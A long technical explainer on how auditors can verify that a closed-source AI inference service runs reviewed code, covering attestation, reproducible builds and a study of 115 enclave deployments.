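# Verifying builds of closed-source AI inference systems for audit

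## What it means to verify a build, and why auditors of AI services need it

Verifying a build means checking that a program in use came from particular source code. Programmers write source code in a form that other people can read. A compiler turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs, and even an expert can read a binary only slowly and with special tools. Someone who has reviewed the source therefore knows little about a running program until they can confirm that it was built from that source.

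This problem is hard to solve for companies that sell access to AI models. The model runs on the company's machines as part of an inference stack, which consists of firmware, drivers, the operating system, numerical libraries, the serving engine that feeds requests to the model, configuration, and the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). An auditor might spend a month testing the model for dangerous abilities, or reading the serving code to confirm that it does not store customers' prompts, but her findings apply only to the version she examined. The company may ship a new version the next morning for ordinary reasons, and the service will look the same from outside. She wants to know whether the software answering requests today is the software she examined.

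### What questioning the service can settle

The simplest check is to send the service questions and see whether the answers look right, which works well for some purposes. *KBF* (2026) presents a test for catching resellers who pass off a cheap model as an expensive one. It compares the reseller's answers with those of the official service on questions near the edge of the model's knowledge, where even stable mistakes serve as a fingerprint. Across 16 commercial endpoints, the test caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, and it raised no false alarms on 16 honest controls. But it needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and there may not be one if the official service is itself under audit.

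An operator who wants to pass can also make the test harder by serving a quantised version of the model, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several outside tests on quantised models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. They trained classifiers to tell the outputs of four original models from those of their quantised versions, using 10,000 training samples per version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about chance, although the same method had told entirely different models apart about 98% of the time. On the smaller models, a statistical comparison of the two sets of texts detected the quantised version less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, the rate at which it would flag an honest provider by chance.

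Those figures date from early 2025, and *KBF* suggests that the statistical methods have improved since. Better methods help less against two evasions that Cai and colleagues describe. An operator can send only a small share of requests to the cheaper model, or can recognise well-known benchmark questions and send those to the real one, so the auditor doesn't see what other users get.

Beyond this lies a limit that no cleverer questioning removes. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, gives a short proof. Let P(w | x) be the probability that a model picks w as the next word after the text x, and let Q(w | x) be any other set of probabilities that uses only words P could have produced. Before a word is drawn, the serving code can add log(Q/P) to the model's score for each word. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the service now gives

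P · exp(log(Q/P)) = Q.

A model whose output probabilities are adjusted by serving code can behave identically to a different model that was trained to give the adjusted probabilities directly. Suppose a model recommends brand A or brand B with equal probability, and the serving code adds log 1.6 to the score of A and log 0.4 to that of B. Customers then see A recommended 80% of the time. They would see the same from an unadjusted model that had learned to prefer A, and they could not tell the two systems apart however many questions they asked.

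Camargo acknowledges that timing measurements, access to the model's word probabilities or open weights can narrow the possibilities in a particular case, and the paper offers no evidence that any large provider steers its answers in this way. For many audits, the case for verifying the build doesn't depend on this proof, because a server that copies every prompt to a third party can give exactly the same answers as one that does not.

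### Source, binary, machine

The alternative is to check the software itself. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof with three links: a review of the source, a build that ties the source to a binary, and an attestation that ties the binary to a running machine.

In the review, a competent person reads the code and judges whether it does what the operator claims. The cryptography in the other two links only connects the reviewed source to the running service. It cannot improve the review, so if the reviewer missed a flaw, a valid proof will still connect the flawed source to the service.

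To verify the build, the reviewer compiles the source and compares the cryptographic hash of the result with that of the operator's binary. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. The method requires a reproducible build, in which the same source, tools and settings always produce a bit-for-bit identical binary. Many builds are not reproducible, since even a timestamp that the compiler writes into the file prevents a match, and large inference stacks have more serious problems. If the hashes match, the reviewer has evidence that the operator's binary came from the source, which is called a source-to-binary link.

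The last link needs special hardware. An enclave (also called a "trusted execution environment", or TEE) is a program or virtual machine that the processor isolates from the machine's operator, so that even an administrator should be unable to read or alter its memory. As the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the code and data loaded into it, and this hash is the enclave's measurement. In remote attestation, the hardware signs the measurement with its own key and sends the signed report to a remote party. That party checks the signature and compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the measurement it expects. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) gives the reference value as μ(β(e)), where e is the source code, β the build procedure and μ the measuring procedure. The scheme works only if everyone who computes this value gets the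 same result.

AI services run mostly on graphics processors, so the attestation has to cover those too. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a signing key fused into each chip at manufacture and a checking service that compares reports from both the graphics processor and the main processor with a manifest of known-good values. The check typically happens once, at startup, and the enclave receives secrets such as the key that decrypts the model weights only afterwards. This order matters to auditors because the measurement doesn't cover weights that arrive later, unless the measured code itself checks their hash. For a similar reason, Camargo proposes a fuller attestation that signs separate hashes of the weights, the rules that adjust the output, the sampling settings and the serving code, together with the time.

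If the operator supplies the reference value, it could give one value to the auditor and another to customers, or run an unreviewed version over a weekend and then switch back. A transparency log guards against this. It is a public, append-only record of released software in which outsiders can detect removals and changes. A customer's program can refuse to talk to any machine whose measurement is missing from the log. Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Dstack*, apply the whole verification process to the service that manages keys in their enclave platform. They publish the source, build it reproducibly, record the hash of each valid binary through a program on a blockchain, which serves as the log, and have an enclave measure the running executable for comparison with that record.

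Every proof of this kind relies on a trusted computing base, the set of components that could break the guarantee if they were faulty or malicious. For an enclave, these are the processor, its firmware and the enclave's own code. The weak point is the signing key. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from a sound chip or from an attacker who has extracted a chip's key, and that researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips.

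### A worked example

Suppose an operator publishes the source code of a small server, which includes the line `keep_prompts = 0`. An auditor reads all the code, is satisfied, and compiles it with the stated tools. She then computes the measurement that an enclave holding this binary should have and gets `7c3a`, which becomes her reference value. (The hashes in this example are invented and four characters long; real ones have 64 or more.) Next, she requests an attestation report from the running service. The report has a valid signature and the measurement `7c3a`, so the machine started with the code she read.

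A week later she asks again. The signature is still valid, so the enclave is genuine, but the measurement is now `b91e`, so it is running different code. The operator explains that one character has changed and hands over the new source, in which the line reads `keep_prompts = 1`. She rebuilds it and gets `b91e`, which confirms the operator's account and shows that the service has begun to keep prompts.

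She could not tell this from the hash alone. The difference between `7c3a` and `b91e` doesn't show how much the server changed, since a complete rewrite would have produced a hash that looked just as different. She learned what the change meant because she could read the new source and rebuild it.

### When the source is secret

Now suppose the operator withholds the source. The auditor asks for a report and receives the hash `7c3a` with a valid signature. She knows only that software with this hash is running. If next week's report contains `b91e`, she also knows that the software changed, but the change could be a security patch or the line that turns on storage.

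Publishing a reference value without the source gives customers only limited assurance. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory, describes a private chat system in which the customer's program checks that the processor and the graphics chip are genuine, then compares the launch measurement with a hash that the laboratory computed once and published. A customer who checks only this learns that the laboratory is running the image it claims to run. The check exposes tampering by the cloud company that hosts the machine and holds the operator to a fixed version, but the customer must still trust the laboratory about what the image does with a prompt.

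Enclaves can also do some of the checks that secrecy prevents outsiders from doing. In an attestable build, an enclave compiles the source and signs a statement that this source produced this binary. *Kettle* (2026) explains that the verifier no longer has to repeat the build, but has to trust the hardware and its chain of signatures instead. In an attestable audit, an enclave runs the audit and signs the verdict together with the hash of the private code or weights examined. In both cases, the verifier needs a reference value for the enclave. *Kettle* notes that earlier work on attestable builds recommended an ordinary reproducible build for the initial enclave image but deferred doing so.

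### The same binary and the same answer

People use "reproducible" for two largely unrelated properties of an AI service. A build is reproducible if compiling the source again gives the same binary, while a model run is reproducible if sending the same prompt again gives the same text.

A server with a perfectly reproducible build can answer the same question differently every time, because most services pick words partly at random. Even with the randomness switched off, rounding in the chip's arithmetic can vary with the other requests being processed. Conversely, if a developer compiles a server on Monday and again on Tuesday, writing the date into the file each time, the two binaries will have different hashes but give word-for-word identical answers. Wilde and colleagues use the term semantic reproducibility for builds that behave the same but differ in their bytes. This kind of match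 is no use for attestation, because the verifier compares hashes.

An auditor who compares measurements needs identical bytes but can ignore variation in the answers. Re-running recorded requests to check a provider's outputs works only if the answers repeat, at least approximately, and the auditor learns little about which binary produced them.

### Who offers attested inference in 2026

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September survey of twenty ways to govern AI systems in use, rates attested inference as "near-term", or roughly two to three years from deployment. According to the survey, Google and Amazon both rent out enclaves, but neither offers attested execution in the service through which it sells access to models. The survey also finds that OpenAI and Anthropic do not document confidential inference, the usual name for running a model inside an enclave.

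Ansari blames product decisions rather than missing technology, and the performance figures seem to support this. NVIDIA claims its own chips run inference at up to 98% of normal speed with the hardware protection on. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype that serves a small Llama model, lengthens the model's main computation by a single-digit percentage, on top of the slowdown from the hardware protection.

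The survey relies on vendor documentation saved on 22 May 2026, and its entry for OpenAI is already out of date. OpenAI now lists Private Intelligence among its business products. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that on 25 November OpenAI released one part of it, which runs models in attested enclaves, to a small group of customers as an alpha, with no date for general availability. According to *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI had not disclosed how the system works. It is therefore unclear whether customers will get a reference value that someone outside the company has tied to source code.

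The survey is right about Anthropic's products but too sweeping about its documents. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security firm Pattern Labs, describes how a provider could run models inside enclaves, but customers cannot buy a service based on this design. Apple and Meta do run enclave-based services, though for their own users' requests. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

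Smaller companies already sell attested inference to anyone. Phala's *Private Inference* describes software that checks whether the measured release is one the customer has chosen to accept before it sends any data. Chutes' *Private inference* marks the enclave-hosted models in its catalogue and warns customers not to claim cryptographic attestation unless they have run the validation.

An outside assessment, *Is private inference real yet?*, found in May 2026 that such offers varied a good deal. It reported that the attestation for models the reseller RedPill obtained from Chutes exposed too little to verify the code behind them. For the models RedPill obtained from Phala, the startup script gave the operator a remote login to the machine. That script was part of the measured code, so a valid attestation report covered the login, and someone had to read the script to find the login.

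## Why an inference stack is hard to rebuild

The auditor in the worked example succeeded because the server was small and she had all of its source. An inference stack is far larger, and its operator usually keeps much of the source secret, so outsiders lack files they would need to compile it. The stack's complexity also makes the rebuild fail even for engineers who have every file, because some step produces a different result the second time.

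Secrecy and unrepeatable builds also need different remedies. A company can end secrecy towards one auditor by signing a contract and showing her the code, but she won't be able to repeat the build if the company's own engineers can't. Neither she nor the company has the source code for some parts, because a chip vendor supplied those parts as binaries.

### The layers of the stack

The table below lists the layers of the stack from the chip upwards. Its last column assumes an enclave that holds a whole virtual machine, in which each layer hashes the next before handing over control. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement for its test of a Google model. "Kernel" has two meanings here. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on the graphics processor, for example to multiply two matrices, while a kernel module is part of the operating system.

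| Layer | Who holds the source | Who could rebuild it | Does a measurement normally cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor microcode and firmware | Processor vendor | Only the vendor | By version number only |
| GPU firmware | GPU vendor | Only the vendor | Yes, in the GPU's own report |
| GPU driver | Public for the kernel modules, GPU vendor for the rest | Anyone for the kernel modules, only the vendor for the rest | Yes, if it is in the image at launch |
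| Operating system | Mostly public | Anyone with the full recipe, unless it needs private keys | Yes |
| Vendors' numerical and communication libraries | Mostly the chip vendor | Mostly only the vendor | Yes, as finished binaries |
| Framework, such as PyTorch | Public, apart from private changes | Anyone with the recipe and the changes | Yes |
| Custom GPU kernels | AI company, open projects or the chip vendor | Whoever holds the source | Often not, because many appear only after launch |
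| Serving engine | Public or AI company | Whoever holds the source | Yes, but not the code it compiles after launch |
| Configuration and filters | AI company | AI company | Only if they are in the image |
| Weights | No source in the usual sense | Nobody, in practice | Only if measured code checks their hash |

Intel and AMD do not publish the source code for their microcode, the low-level instructions a processor uses to carry out ordinary ones, or for the firmware of the secure processor that manages enclaves. Trask and colleagues trust this layer without checking it, since the same vendor's key signs the attestation report anyway.

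NVIDIA published part of its Linux driver for graphics processors in 2022. It did not publish the firmware of a management processor on the chip or the parts of the driver that run outside the operating system's kernel, according to Spiria's *Nvidia frees its Linux drivers* (2022). Those parts include the driver that AI programs call to use CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its chips. The published part may also contain less than the old driver did. *Open Source?* (cypherpunks2, 2025), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, states that NVIDIA moved the code for low-level control into a binary that the chip loads and runs itself. This claim comes from one anonymous comment, but it fits what Spiria reported.

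Linux's source code is public, and anyone with a complete recipe can rebuild a Linux image unless the recipe includes a secret. Google publishes the source code and reference values for the guest operating system that Trask and colleagues used, but outsiders cannot reproduce its individual builds because each build takes private signing keys as inputs.

The upper layers belong mostly to the AI company, so the main obstacle to rebuilding them is secrecy. A configuration file doesn't need to be compiled, and a hash is enough to identify it. But a company has reasons to keep its filters (the programs that screen prompts and answers) secret, since a published filter is easier to evade. It may also want to change them without issuing a new image. The changed filters then enter the enclave after launch, so the measurement doesn't cover them. Camargo's proof showed that a small adjustment at this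 layer can change the answers as much as retraining would.

Training produces a model's weights, and repeating a training run to check them would cost about as much as the original run. An auditor can test the weights file she receives and record its hash to identify the model she tested, but she has no inexpensive equivalent of recompiling to confirm how the company made it.

### What the AI company cannot rebuild either

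Even if the AI company opens everything it has to the auditor, the auditor still can't see the source code for the closed half of the GPU driver or the vendor's numerical libraries. NVIDIA's (2020) terms for its CUDA software prohibit users from reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling any part of it. These terms also bind the AI company, so its engineers are in much the same position as the auditor.

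Enclaves make the driver a little easier to audit because, according to NVIDIA, its confidential computing feature works only with the open kernel modules. Any operator who uses the feature therefore runs modules whose source code people can read. The driver's closed components are the same whichever modules the operator installs. NVIDIA also said when it released the open modules that all driver components must come from the same release, so an auditor cannot build the modules from one release and run them with the closed libraries of another.

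Even an open project can ship prebuilt binaries. FlashInfer is a public library of GPU kernels for language models, and its *Installation* page describes an optional package of precompiled kernels for all the chips it supports. One version of that package on the Python Package Index is a 91.3-megabyte file with no source distribution. A volunteer who prepared the package for the Linux distribution Gentoo noted in June 2026 that the kernels ship only as a binary, with "no upstream source release". The installation guide gives a command for building the package, but the package's description says that its contents come from the project's download server, so the command seems to download finished kernels and pack them into a file.

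The index does publish a hash for the file. If the auditor finds a file with that hash in the operator's image, she knows that the operator is using the unaltered public package, but she still cannot read its 91 megabytes of machine code.

### Builds that fail with every file in hand

PyTorch, the open framework, has a fairly good record of reproducible builds. The Reproducible Builds project compiles Debian Linux packages repeatedly under varied conditions, and its results page *pytorch* shows that builds of PyTorch 2.6.0 were identical in March 2025. But that package presumably left out NVIDIA's GPU code, because Debian's main archive accepts only free software.

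Debian has also had trouble with GPU code in ffmpeg, a program that converts video. The project's *Notes for ffmpeg* report that CUDA-related files differ between builds and list the cause as undetermined.

A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, shows one way such differences can arise. The poster compiled the same four-line file twice with nvcc, NVIDIA's compiler for GPU code, from CUDA 12.6, and the two results had different hashes. The file defined a single constant in an anonymous namespace, a C++ construct that keeps a name private to its file. The compiler generated a longer name for the constant to keep it unique, and one number in that name was 37308 after the first run and 37378 after the second. This did not change what the program computes. Removing the anonymous namespace made the build deterministic.

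NVIDIA's *CUDA Compiler Driver NVCC*, the manual for release 13.4, now describes an apparent remedy. The `--frandom-seed` option replaces the random numbers in such names with a value that the developer supplies, which must be different for each file. This solves the problem only for projects in the stack that adopt the option and share their values with anyone who wants to rebuild them.

The poster's concern was Bazel, a build system that relies on unchanged inputs producing an unchanged file. Large companies use such systems so that an engineer who edits one file need not recompile all the others; the system fetches the earlier results from a cache. A release can therefore contain pieces that different machines compiled months apart. An outsider who has the source but not the cache must compile everything afresh, and any piece that went through a non-deterministic compiler will differ.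 The outsider also needs the company's own compilers and settings, which may exist nowhere else. Ordinary causes such as timestamps and build paths add further differences. Wilde and colleagues, in their study of 115 deployments, add that when several organisations contribute to an enclave, the developers may not control the build environment, although every component can alter the final measurement.

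A little arithmetic shows why scale matters so much. *Numbat* presents a machine-learning framework written from scratch to avoid outside dependencies. A normal GPU installation, according to *Numbat* (2026), takes up gigabytes across hundreds of packages whose versions depend on one another. Suppose that an image has 300 components, that each rebuilds identically 99% of the time, and that they fail independently. The chance that the whole image rebuilds identically is

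0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. On average three components differ, and one is enough to change the hash. To give the image an even chance, each component would have to rebuild identically about 99.77% of the time.

These figures are illustrative, and they assume that components fail independently, which is probably untrue of real software. Components that share a compiler tend to fail for the same reason, which makes it more likely that none fails. If all 300 succeeded or failed together, the image would match 99% of the time. Shared causes are also easier to fix, since one compiler option might repair dozens of components.

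The auditor also learns more if the operator reports a hash for each component instead of a single hash over the whole image. She could find that 297 of 300 components match and ask about the other three, whereas a mismatch in the single hash would show only that something differs.

### Kernels compiled after the measurement

Inference software often produces its fastest code only after the enclave has started and the hardware has measured it. The best way to multiply two matrices depends on the chip, the model and the number of requests being processed together, so the software compiles suitable kernels once these are known.

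vLLM, an open serving engine, does this by default. As vLLM's *torch.compile integration* explains, the engine traces the model's code at start-up, splits it into pieces and compiles them, and it finishes before it serves any request. The set of kernels from this step is then fixed, which helps an auditor, but the step comes after the launch measurement. DeepSeek's *DeepGEMM*, a library for multiplying matrices, and its *DeepEP*, which moves data between chips, compile all their kernels at run time. FlashInfer describes its core package as one that compiles or downloads kernels on first use.

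Installing precompiled kernels reduces run-time compilation but doesn't eliminate it. FlashInfer's optional packages cover most kernels, and an older version of its documentation says that FlashInfer compiles any missing ones at run time. In *Ahead of time compilation of "CUDA Kernels"?*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user who thought a precompiled package was in place posted a log of the engine calling a compiler while it ran. The compiler stopped because the machine lacked a file it needed, and if the file had been there, the user might never have noticed the compilation.

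Late compilation does not have to break the proof. If the measured image contains the kernels' source, the compiler and all the settings, the measurement covers everything that determines the compiled code. An auditor who has reviewed those inputs and trusts the compiler can trust its output without seeing a hash of it. This no longer holds when compiled code comes from outside the image.

Caches are the most likely way for a kernel that doesn't match its source to enter the stack. vLLM saves its compiled kernels in a directory that machines with the same environment can share, and its documentation suggests copying the directory into a deployment to shorten startup. The engine looks up each saved kernel by a key computed from the settings and the model's code. The key describes the inputs that should have produced the kernel, but it doesn't prove that the stored file was built from them.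 Mismatches already happen by accident. vLLM warns that its cache is "unfortunately not always correct", usually because the key leaves out a relevant factor. An operator who can write to the directory could presumably also place a different kernel under the expected key.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers inference software for its own AI chips that compiles every model at start-up. The compiler produces a separate binary for each combination of text length and batch size that the operator wants to serve. AWS's *Compilation Cache* adds an optional shared store that lets one machine load what another compiled, even after a restart. This saves time across a large fleet, but a machine may then run a binary that was neither in its image nor compiled on it. An outsider who has the source but cannot reach the store has no copy of that binary to compare.

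Operators can close the gap in two ways. They can compile everything beforehand and include the results in the image, where the launch measurement covers them, but the auditor must then be able to reproduce the compilation, or she is left with an opaque binary. They can also turn compilation off, using the `--enforce-eager` setting in vLLM, but this makes responses slower.

Some hardware also lets the enclave measure kernels as it loads them. Intel's older SGX enclaves and AMD's SEV-SNP report a single measurement, but Wilde and colleagues point out that Intel's newer TDX has five measurement registers, four of which software can update while the enclave runs. Code inside the enclave could add the hash of each new kernel to one of these. The verifier would then need a reference value for that register too, which she can compute only if the compiler produces the same bytes for her.

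Tuning can make even machines with the same image run different kernels. vLLM can time several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest. Its documentation includes a tuning log for one matrix multiplication, in which the fastest version took 0.0130 milliseconds and the second fastest took 0.0134. If a slightly warmer chip reversed that order on one machine, it would keep a different version from the others, and its answers might differ slightly because the versions may round differently. vLLM leaves this tuning off by default because it can take minutes.

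*EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service whose answers others can reproduce byte for byte, requires operators to switch off such tuning and use exact versions of CUDA and the driver. It also tells them to identify each container image (a file that bundles a program with the software it needs) by its hash, because someone can move a tag to another image. An operator who follows these rules loses some speed and must delay updates, including security fixes, until someone has checked the new combination of software.

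### Many machines and frequent releases

A large service may send a request through several machines, perhaps one that checks the account, one that filters the prompt and a group that runs the model, and these may have different images. An attestation report covers only the machine that signed it. To cover the whole service, the auditor needs a reference value for every image that can handle a request, and some assurance that these machines won't pass requests to machines running any other image. During an update the old and new versions run side by side, so she needs reference values for both. Trask and colleagues ran their test on one virtual machine with a single graphics processor, and they leave clusters to future work.

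Releases can also come faster than anyone can review them. Between 4 and 15 May 2026, FlashInfer released seven versions of its precompiled package, including one release candidate. Operators don't have to install every version, but a reviewer who spent a month on the first would finish several versions behind. If she had the source code, she could save time by reading only the lines that changed, but a package of compiled kernels doesn't include source lines to compare.

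### Whether the lowest layers matter less

Trask and colleagues respond to worries about closed firmware at the bottom of the stack by arguing that every user of a given processor gets the same microcode and secure-processor firmware, so an operator cannot prepare a special version for one victim. The attestation key depends on the firmware's security version, which stops a machine from misreporting that version, and a verifier can refuse any version below a minimum she sets.

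Intel's signature on its firmware guards well against the threat that an auditor of an AI company usually has in mind, that the company will change its software after she leaves. The company cannot alter the firmware and still obtain a valid signature for it. Firmware also seems to have little effect on a model's output. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) compared the numbers inside models across different hardware and software and found that minor firmware differences did not change them.

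It helps less against a flaw in the firmware itself, because if every customer has the same firmware, they all have the flaw. A report from a flawed version passes until the vendor issues a fix and verifiers raise the minimum version they accept. Cankaya's result doesn't help here, because firmware can expose an enclave's memory without changing the model's answers.

The argument also depends on the vendor and the operator being different companies. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer do not collude against the user. Amazon designs its own AI chips, supplies their compiler and runs the data centre. An AI company that designed chips solely for its own use would be their only customer, so a guarantee that every customer gets the same firmware would mean little.

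The reply also doesn't apply to the vendor's libraries, although they too are closed and anyone can download the same files, because the AI company chooses which version to install and that choice can affect the answers. Cankaya found that major updates to the kernel libraries shifted a model's internal values by 1% to 5%. He measured differences between CUDA 11.8 and 12.0, for example, but none between 12.8 and 12.9 on the chip he used for that comparison.

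The processor's signing key authenticates the firmware's version but not a library's. The auditor can still confirm that the operator installed the ordinary version of a library by comparing the file's hash with that of the vendor's public download, as she could with FlashInfer's package. If the vendor supplied a library privately to one AI company, she has no public download to compare it with.

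## How often attested software can be rebuilt: a study of 115 deployments

Wilde and colleagues tried to rebuild 115 deployments of enclave software and obtained a matching measurement for ten, even though plenty of enclave software is much simpler than an inference stack and many of its developers publish the source so that strangers can check it.

### How the researchers chose and tested the projects

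The study drew 232 candidates from a public list of open-source SGX projects on GitHub and 35 from the cloud marketplaces of Microsoft and Google. It included software that ran in an enclave or supplied code for one, and excluded inactive projects and marketplace products that a customer could buy only after talking to the vendor. A project counted as active if its code had changed at least once since January 2020 and its owners had not archived it or marked it unfit for production. This left 95 projects from the list and 21 from the marketplaces, with one in both, for a total of 115. Versions of the same program for different kinds of enclave counted separately.

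To attempt a rebuild, the researchers needed source code, build instructions and a reference measurement. If the developers had not stated a reference measurement, the researchers derived one from the released binary. They compiled the latest release using the public instructions and compared its measurement with the reference. Only an identical measurement counted as success. If the build failed or the measurements differed, they asked the developers for help and tried again.

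Most of the 115 deployments could not be checked by rebuilding because they lacked source code, a reference value, or both. Of these, 59 had source code but no reference value, seven had a reference value but no source code, and 22 had neither. These 88 deployments make up 77% of the sample, the figure given in the body of the paper, which the abstract rounds to 80%. Of the remaining 27, seven matched their reference values when rebuilt from public documentation alone, and three more matched after the developers supplied unpublished information. The other 17 never matched, including two that did not compile because they depended on components that were no longer available.

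The researchers reproduced ten of the 115 deployments, or 8.7%, but that rate counts many projects as unreproducible when nobody could test them. Some of the 59 with source code might build identically every time. Their developers could easily supply the missing reference value, since anyone who has the binary can compute it. Where the researchers had both source code and a reference value, they reproduced 37% of the projects.

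Customers of the seven deployments with only a reference value can check a hash but not what it stands for, like the Hazy Research users described earlier. *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, the abstract of a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, says that a third party often provides such values, with no mechanism for auditing where they came from.

### What stopped the rebuilds

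Most of the usual causes of a mismatch between builds are mundane. A compiler may write the time, or the name of the folder it ran in, into the binary. Disks can list the same files in different orders, which changes the output of a build tool that processes them in the order listed. The machine's language settings or a newer version of the compiler can also change the result. *No Snake Oil* (2026) lists all of these as recurring findings of earlier research. *SoK* (2025), a survey of reproducibility in software packages, adds digital signatures, which an outsider cannot recreate without the signing key.

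CCF is Microsoft's framework for running shared applications in enclaves. The researchers compiled version 5.0.6 for SGX without difficulty, but the measurement didn't match the release's because they had built it in a different folder. The developers explained that their release machines used `/_w/CCF`, and with that path the measurement matched. CCF has since moved to AMD's enclaves, and the researchers reproduced the newer version without help. According to Microsoft's *Reproducible Build*, each release now comes with a script for repeating the build and a file that records the build environment, the build date and the exact version of the source.

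Gramine, which runs ordinary Linux programs inside SGX, had misleading documentation. The researchers built version 1.8 on Ubuntu 22.04, a documented platform, and got the wrong measurement. To match the official release, they had to use Debian 11 with the exact dependencies, compiler flags and environment variables that the developers gave them.

The enclave of Ternoa, a blockchain project, compiled only after the researchers fixed several problems by hand, and the result still differed from the release. The developers told the researchers that some of the dependencies needed for an exact match remained unknown.

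In other projects, the developers made choices that rule out a match. Nginx-SGX and MongoDB-SGX, enclave versions of a web server and a database, generate a new certificate during every build. The hardware's measurement includes the certificate, so even the developers get a different measurement each time. They could avoid this by sending the certificate to the enclave after attestation, but they chose the design that was easier to deploy.

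Secret Network, a blockchain that promises to keep its contracts private, signs its SGX enclave with an undisclosed key. The researchers could not reproduce the measurement of version 1.14.0, which they attribute to the embedded secret, and they call the project unreproducible by design. This explanation may be incomplete. In *Reproducible builds for enclave binaries*, a discussion on the project's issue tracker, one participant also blamed the private key, but another replied that anyone could sign a rebuild with a dummy key and compare the enclave hashes. The security firm Trail of Bits supports the reply in *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* (2024), which states that SGX leaves the signer out of the measurement. If so, the signature alone would not change the measurement, and something else in the build probably differed.

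The researchers had more success with a newer Secret Network product, which runs a whole virtual machine in the enclave. They reproduced its measurement on AMD's SEV-SNP, but three of the five values did not match on Intel's TDX, and the developers did not answer when asked why.

### Why a wrong hash does not reveal its cause

The researchers learned the cause of failure in nine of the 20 cases where they asked for help. They received no reply about 11 of the 17 deployments that never matched, and tried to diagnose two of those 11 themselves.

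One was Mystikos, another Microsoft tool for running Linux programs in SGX. Its build depended on the folder it was compiled in, but not on the time or on compiler randomness. The researchers found the original folder name inside the published binary and rebuilt with it, but the hash still did not match. They then switched the disk format from ext4 to xfs or btrfs, which changed the hash, and recompiling with the corrected path produced another hash. They could not tell whether any of these attempts had brought them closer, because comparing hashes does not reveal how much two builds differ.

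The number of combinations to try grows quickly with each uncertain feature of the original build environment. If five features are in doubt and each has four plausible settings, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Even if one of them is right, a hash from any of the other 1,023 doesn't show how many of its settings were correct. The correct setting may also be missing from the list. The researchers ruled out the time, the folder, the disk format and compiler randomness for MobileCoin, a payment network and the second project they examined, but they still do not know why the measurement differs.

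Developers can find out why two builds differ much more easily than auditors can, because they can look inside both. *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE* (Lilly, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the Linux kernel. A kernel build produces about 4,800 object files and then joins them together. Lilly built the kernel twice, hashed every object file from each build, and compared the hashes to find which files differed. The causes included a timestamped archive of header files and a new signing key generated for each build. After removing each cause, he rebuilt and compared again until the two kernels were identical. This was a proof of concept on the standard public kernel with module signing switched off, and Meta's production kernel has further changes. An auditor who has only a published measurement cannot use this method, because it requires the object files from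 the original build.

### Tools that fix the inputs

Many developers try to standardise their builds with Docker, which makes container images from a list of steps called a Dockerfile. A step that installs a library normally fetches whatever version is current, so the same Dockerfile can produce a different image a month later.

*It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) measured how often this approach gives identical results. Of 1,123 Dockerfiles from public projects that built successfully, 30 (2.7%) produced the same image twice in a row. Fixing the timestamps through Docker's settings made another 209 reproducible. The other 884 still differed, often because the image had kept installation logs or caches. Solarin ran both builds on one platform, so an outsider with a different machine would probably reproduce fewer images.

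Nix, Bazel and Yocto are stricter. Nix, for example, requires developers to identify everything a build downloads by its hash, and it runs the build in a sandbox that blocks access to undeclared files. Wilde and colleagues compared success rates by build system after excluding the 31 academic projects, none of which they had reproduced. The counts in the third column are calculated from the percentages they report.

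| Main build system | Projects | Reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nix, Bazel or Yocto | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |
| Prebuilt Docker image | 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
| Dockerfile | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| None specified | 57 | 3 | 5.3% |

Differences this large would be unlikely if the build system were unrelated to success (p = 0.012). But one more or one fewer success would move the top rate to 57% or 29%. Teams that adopt Nix also tend to care already about reproducible builds, and they might have done well with other tools.

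A larger study suggests that the tools do help. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from past versions of Nix's software collection and compared them with the originals. Between 69% and 91% were identical, depending on the version, and the share trended upward over time. Embedded dates caused about 15% of the failures. Edgeless Systems' *Reproduce released artifacts*, which explains how to rebuild an enclave product made with Bazel and Nix, warns that quirks of the host machine may still affect the result.

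A match also doesn't rule out malicious code, because a rebuild that starts from the same opaque binary as the original will reproduce any malicious code that the binary inserts. Trail of Bits reproduced Intel's Nix-based build of its own SGX enclaves, but found that the build downloaded a precompiled development kit without checking its hash. At the time of that review, MobileCoin gave outsiders a prebuilt Docker image for compiling its enclave. The image was hundreds of megabytes and hard to audit, so users had to trust MobileCoin that it was safe.

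### What developers said about their priorities

Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 SGX developers, half of them academics. Only one described reproducibility as a priority in his project, where a build that did not reproduce would block a release. Eight said it had little or no priority. Seven took "reproducible" to mean that other people could replicate published results or an application's output, and only three took it to mean that the same source produces the same binary.

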